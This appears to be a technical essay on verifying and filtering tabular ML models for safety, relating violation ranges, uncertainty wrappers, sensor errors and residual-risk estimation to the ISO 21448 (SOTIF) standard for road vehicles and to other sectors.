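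Abstention helps less as the model answers more inputs. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) tests abstention in numerical prediction on 18 tabular datasets. On the concrete dataset, abstention reduced the typical error by 33.5% when the model answered 50 to 60% of the rows, but by only 16.6% when it answered 80 to 90%. On two other datasets, the error at 80 to 90% was about 6% higher than without abstention.

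Filtering by uncertainty also misses some broken rules. If a filter rejected predictions below 60% confidence from Kumar's unconstrained XGBoost model, it would reject the reported counterexamples to rules C and D, which both had a probability of 54%. It would still accept the prediction of sliding at the site with groundwater at 5.65 m, which had 91% confidence. An output check for rule A would catch that prediction.

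Comparing inputs with the training data can miss a different kind of violation. Kumar distinguishes violations in regions without data from violations where the data contradict the model. Rule D is an example of the second kind. Its region contains one recorded site, where the ground didn't slide, yet the model predicts sliding elsewhere in the region. A filter that accepts anything close to a known site might let this prediction through.

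An older project from the car industry shows that a resemblance check can stop a car from braking for a pedestrian. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022) describes an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network compresses the relevant part of the image and reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unlike the training data, and the car then doesn't brake.

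The driver is therefore the fallback. The team's hazard analysis partly supports this, because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but can do almost nothing about sudden needless braking. However, once the system rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so one bad image is enough to stop the system from braking for that person at all.

The check cut false detections on verification images within 80 m from 330 to 23, which brought the rate below the required 0.1% per image. But missed pedestrians rose from 210 to 2,972, and all the additional misses were within 50 m. These counts make the trade-off look worse than it would be on a real road, where many other objects could trigger false braking, because about 97% of the images showed a pedestrian. The system also braked in all 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian.

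Borg and colleagues switched the check off at distances below 10 m, where it couldn't reliably distinguish pedestrians from cylinders. They attribute the unreliability to having too few close-up images in the training data.

The additional misses were also mostly men, although the data contained almost equal numbers of images of men, women and children. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were men, 203 were children and 13 were women. The system still met its overall limit of 7% missed pedestrians within 50 m, so a developer who checked only that limit would not have noticed that the filter was rejecting mostly men.

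## Where driving conditions and input ranges differ

A violation range is closely related to a "triggering condition" in ISO 21448. Czarnecki and Kuwajima apply this term to single components as well as whole cars. For a component, it means a combination of conditions that makes the component's output hazardously wrong. Conrad and Schildbach describe how a supplier can develop a component as an "element out of context", without knowing which vehicle it will go into. The supplier documents the component's triggering conditions and assumptions of use, and the carmaker checks whether those assumptions hold in the actual vehicle.

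The supplier of a tabular model could hand over its violation ranges in the same way, with assumptions such as "the friction estimate is accurate to within 0.05". But the main terms of the two procedures match only in part:

| SOTIF | Tabular model | What carries over | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Violation range | Both describe when a system without faults gives a bad output | The condition is part of the world, while the range limits recorded features |
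| Functional insufficiency | Learned defect | Both are weaknesses that stay hidden until certain inputs occur | SOTIF includes gaps in the specification, which a solver can't find |
| Operational design domain | Permitted inputs | Both limit use and need a fallback outside the limits | A car must sense whether it is inside, while a filter only compares numbers |
| Acceptance criterion | Property | Developers write both down before they judge the system | A criterion may allow a certain rate of harm, while a single input can break a property |

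The gap model has both kinds of functional insufficiency. The 70 m gap at 105 km/h and a friction of 0.35 is a performance insufficiency. The lack of any minimum gap below 100 km/h is an insufficiency of specification, and a solver can't find it because there is no rule for the model to violate at those speeds. ISO gives almost the same example, an adaptive cruise control that follows too closely because the specification of its following distance is incomplete.

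Acceptance criteria and properties can also be similar. ISO allows a criterion to consist of physical parameters that define when a behaviour is hazardous, and an 80 m minimum gap would qualify. But if the criterion is a maximum number of incidents per hour, a model could easily meet it and still violate the property.

### When the recorded friction is wrong

Suppose a car is travelling at 105 km/h on a road with a true friction of 0.25, but its sensors estimate 0.45. The gap model's failing region ends at 0.4, so the filter passes the row and the model returns 70 m. With the correct friction, it would have returned 100 m. Under full braking, the car needs about 173 m to stop on this road, compared with about 96 m if the friction were 0.45.

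The solver's proof still holds, because the 80 m rule doesn't apply at a recorded friction of 0.45. An output check would accept the 70 m output for the same reason. ISO allows for such errors in its definition of a scene, where it calls the perceived scene an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth".

The cause of the error determines which standard covers it. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts sensor problems by origin. Interference from the environment, such as spray or fog, corresponds to the triggering conditions and performance limits of SOTIF. Worn hardware, poor calibration and software errors are faults under ISO 26262. The filter can't distinguish the two kinds of problem because it receives the same value, 0.45, in both cases.

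One remedy is to add a safety margin. If the friction estimate is never wrong by more than 0.2, developers can require the 80 m gap up to a recorded friction of 0.6. This produces the L-shaped failing region from the earlier example, which includes the misread row. But the region fills 4.3% of the domain instead of 0.9%, and the filter also diverts cars whose sensors correctly report a friction of 0.55.

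Developers can limit these false rejections by adding a feature for sensor quality and using the wide margin only when the quality is poor. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) uses such features in an "uncertainty wrapper", a program around a model that estimates how likely the model's output is to be wrong. The wrapper receives information about conditions such as rain or a dirty lens. A decision tree divides the operating conditions into areas with similar error rates, and experts can read and check the result. A separate check, for example of the GPS position, tests whether the model is being used where its developers intended.

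The idea also works outside vehicles. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) applies it to models that identify types of blood cells from measured marker intensities, which are close to tabular data.

Developers need examples of poor readings to learn how sensor quality affects errors. Possenti and colleagues have released a toolkit with 94 routines that disturb camera, lidar and radar recordings at four levels of severity and label each affected frame. But a quality feature helps only with problems that someone has thought to measure. For example, a thin layer of clear ice could cause a wrong friction estimate even on a bright day with a clean lens.

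### When the danger develops over time

ISO defines a scene as a snapshot and a scenario as a sequence of scenes. A row of features is like a scene. Hodge and colleagues count a scenario as a triggering condition if it exposes a weakness that breaks a safety limit at any moment, so they have to run the whole scenario to check.

A model can satisfy its rule on every row and still control a car badly. Suppose the developers repair the gap model so that it returns 80 m throughout the failing region. On a road with a friction of 0.35, it returns 50 m just below 100 km/h and 80 m just above. The vehicle ahead is travelling at a steady 100 km/h, and the car is following at 50 m.

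When the car reaches 100 km/h, the model sets the target gap to 80 m. The car has to slow down to widen the gap, but as soon as it drops below 100 km/h, the model sets the target back to 50 m. The car could stay about 50 m behind for the whole trip even though every output satisfies the property, because the property limits only the target gap, while the danger depends on the actual gap.

A feature that covers a window of time can fix this. If the model used the highest speed of the last 30 seconds, it would still output 80 m after the car slowed down. The car would then add the missing 30 m in 15 seconds by driving 2 m/s slower than the vehicle ahead.

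Groß and colleagues use time windows to recognise traffic signs. As the car approaches a sign, a buffer stores the model's successive outputs. The wrapper calculates measures such as the share of these outputs that agree and the number of different signs among them. The buffer is cleared when the car comes to another sign.

They caution against treating successive readings as independent. If each of three images has a 10% chance of being misread, multiplying gives a 0.1% chance that all three are misread. But the same dirt on the lens may spoil all three, so the true chance could be close to 10%.

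Time windows also make the solver's search harder. Ten readings each of speed and friction amount to 20 features instead of two, and the search would include sequences in which the car jumps from 0 to 130 km/h between readings. Developers would have to add limits on acceleration to rule these out.

Jain and colleagues instead verify whether a series of the model's actions, together with their consequences, can lead to an unsafe situation. If their solver doesn't support a condition directly, they encode it as additional trees and variables. For the gap model, developers would also have to describe how the vehicle ahead can behave, and the proof would hold only if that description were correct.

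### Rare, severe and impossible cases

ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Betschinske and colleagues show how both enter the calculation of an acceptable rate R of hazardous behaviour:

R = A / (P(E) · P(C|E) · P(S|C))

Here A is the acceptable rate of harm. P(E) is the probability that the hazardous behaviour occurs in circumstances where it can cause harm, P(C|E) is the probability that nobody can then control the situation, and P(S|C) is the probability that the result is severe enough to count.

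Suppose another car is following closely in 20% of the cases where the system brakes needlessly, its driver can't react in time in 25% of those cases, and 40% of the resulting collisions injure someone. Then 2% of needless brakings cause an injury (0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40). If one injury per 10 million km is acceptable, the system may brake needlessly once per 200,000 km.

A property contains none of these factors. At 105 km/h and a friction of 0.35, a gap of 79.9 m breaks the 80 m rule just as a gap of 5 m does. Zhao and colleagues measure a share of the input space, and Naik and colleagues count regions, but neither result depends on how often real inputs fall there or how much harm would follow.

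Average error can also hide how severe the failures are. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines how sensor noise affects a driving model's planned path. Two kinds of noise can cause the same average error even though one leads mostly to mild failures and the other to severe ones. The paper therefore sets a noise limit for each scenario and a separate limit on the rate of severe failures. It argues that a single noise limit for all six scenarios would be needlessly strict in four of them.

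The solver also considers combinations that can't occur. If the gap model had air temperature as a third feature, the solver might return a counterexample with an icy friction of 0.1 at 30 °C. Besides keeping the search close to the training data, as Varshney and colleagues do, developers could exclude such cases with a constraint, where T is the temperature in °C:

T > 20 ⇒ μ ≥ 0.2

Every constraint of this kind is an assumption, and this one is wrong. Spilled oil can make a road very slippery in summer, and a defective sensor can report ice in any weather. The filter should therefore divert the excluded rows instead of passing them to the model. If such rows are impossible, diverting them causes no false rejections. If one appears, either the assumption or the sensor is wrong, and the developers should find out which.

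### Estimating the risk from unlisted failures

A finished solver search covers one written rule, but SOTIF also has to cover failures that nobody has described, and engineers can only estimate the risk of those.

Betschinske and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten ways to shorten the test drives used for this estimate. All had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. A draft specification, ISO/TS 5083, suggests about as much test driving for Level 3 as for Level 2, far less than the usual calculation would require.

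One of the ten approaches uses redundancy. If a camera and a radar each miss one object in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same object once in a million. Developers can then test each sensor for its own errors, which are much more common than joint ones. But the estimate is too low if the sensors share a weakness. If one object in 10,000 is of a kind that neither sensor can detect, the true rate of joint misses is at least 100 times the estimate.

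The number of failures a test allows also matters. The earlier test for emergency braking required 3 million kilometres without a needless braking. To allow one, developers have to choose a distance τ for which

e^(−A·τ) · (1 + A·τ) ≤ α

With the same A and α as before, this gives about 4.7 million kilometres. They must make this choice before the test starts.

Other researchers estimate how likely the next case is to reveal a new kind of failure. The basic method, the Good–Turing estimator of 1953, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases, since many one-off failures suggest that other kinds have not yet been seen. If 10,000 cases contain 20 kinds of failure that each occurred once, the estimate is 20/10,000, or 0.2%.

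Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend this idea to situations with little data. They grouped 275 hospital admissions by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code, and about 95% of the admissions fell in groups with fewer than five records. We can learn little about any particular model from this figure, because almost any dataset this small would give a high one if divided so finely. The paper also defines a version that weights each situation by the harm a failure would cause, which adds the severity that a property leaves out.

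The Good–Turing estimate becomes unreliable if developers check it repeatedly and stop as soon as they like the result. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) solve this problem with an upper bound on the probability of a new kind of failure. The bound remains valid no matter when developers stop. They tested it on recorded sessions of AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. It took 3,045 sessions on average to bring the bound below 10%. When they used a cheaper automatic judge and checked only some of its labels, they needed 896 correct labels but 8,943 sessions.

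A 10% chance of a new kind of failure would be far too high for a car. The method also works only if the test cases come from the same distribution as real use or differ from it in a known way. For a tabular model with recorded outcomes, the method could still complement the solver by covering errors that break no written rule.

### Learning from use

According to Betschinske and colleagues, the monitoring that Clause 13 requires after release includes checking whether the earlier estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. Nolte and colleagues argue that if evidence shows a risk was underestimated, the company must carry out a new evaluation and make any necessary updates. In severe cases, the company must be able to ground the fleet until it has dealt with the problem.

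Monitoring could also reveal the misread friction. Suppose a car has a near miss at 105 km/h, and investigators measure a friction of 0.25 where the log shows 0.45. The developers could widen the margin or add a quality feature, then search for violation ranges again. Someone has to turn the incident into a new rule or feature first, which the solver can't do.

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) partly automates the use of field data. It divides the operational design domain into situations, such as clear daylight or fog at dawn, updates the estimated failure rate of each one as new data arrive, and weights the rates by how often each situation occurs. In street images, the paper's detector found 65% of people both overall and in clear daylight, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Such fog is so rare that these misses barely affect the overall figure.

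Misread conditions can also distort the monitoring. If a log shows the wrong friction, the near miss is counted under the wrong kind of road. Herd and colleagues tested this type of error by moving records from clear days to foggy dawns. Their estimate for foggy dawns, which allows for the small sample, is 25% before any records are moved. By their formula, wrongly assigning 1% of the clear-day records to foggy dawns would raise it to 51%.

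A filter creates another blind spot, because developers no longer see how the model would have handled the diverted rows. They can run the model on those rows in shadow mode, recording its outputs without acting on them. For some tabular models, this still leaves out part of the evidence needed to correct the model. For example, a lender that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid the loan.

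### From road vehicles to other sectors

ISO 21448 applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers functions that depend on situational awareness derived from complex sensors and algorithms. It isn't intended for functions such as airbags, which have well-established safety methods, and it excludes cybersecurity threats, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434.

The cybersecurity exclusion may matter more for tabular models, because people often supply the inputs themselves. If a loan applicant's true income lies inside a violation range, the applicant can report a slightly different figure and get past the filter. This has the same effect as the misread friction, but the error is deliberate. Once applicants learn where the limits are, past error rates would be a poor guide to how often this happens.

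ISO's committee draft *Earth moving machinery* extends SOTIF to construction and mining machines at automation levels 1 to 5. Like SOTIF, it excludes cybersecurity. It also excludes machines that keep learning during operation. The same restriction would make sense for violation ranges, because they apply only to one trained model. The draft does cover existing systems that developers adapt to a new operational design domain, much as a lender might reuse a credit model in another country.

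These machines still sense their surroundings and move, so the draft departs only slightly from cars. Hodge and colleagues make a similar departure by using Clause 7 to analyse an indoor robot. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) takes a broader view and identifies the explicit treatment of unknown, unsafe scenarios as SOTIF's original contribution.

No published work seems to apply ISO 21448 to a tabular model in a field such as lending or medicine. The blood-cell study uses similar data, but it relies on uncertainty wrappers rather than the standard's search for triggering conditions.
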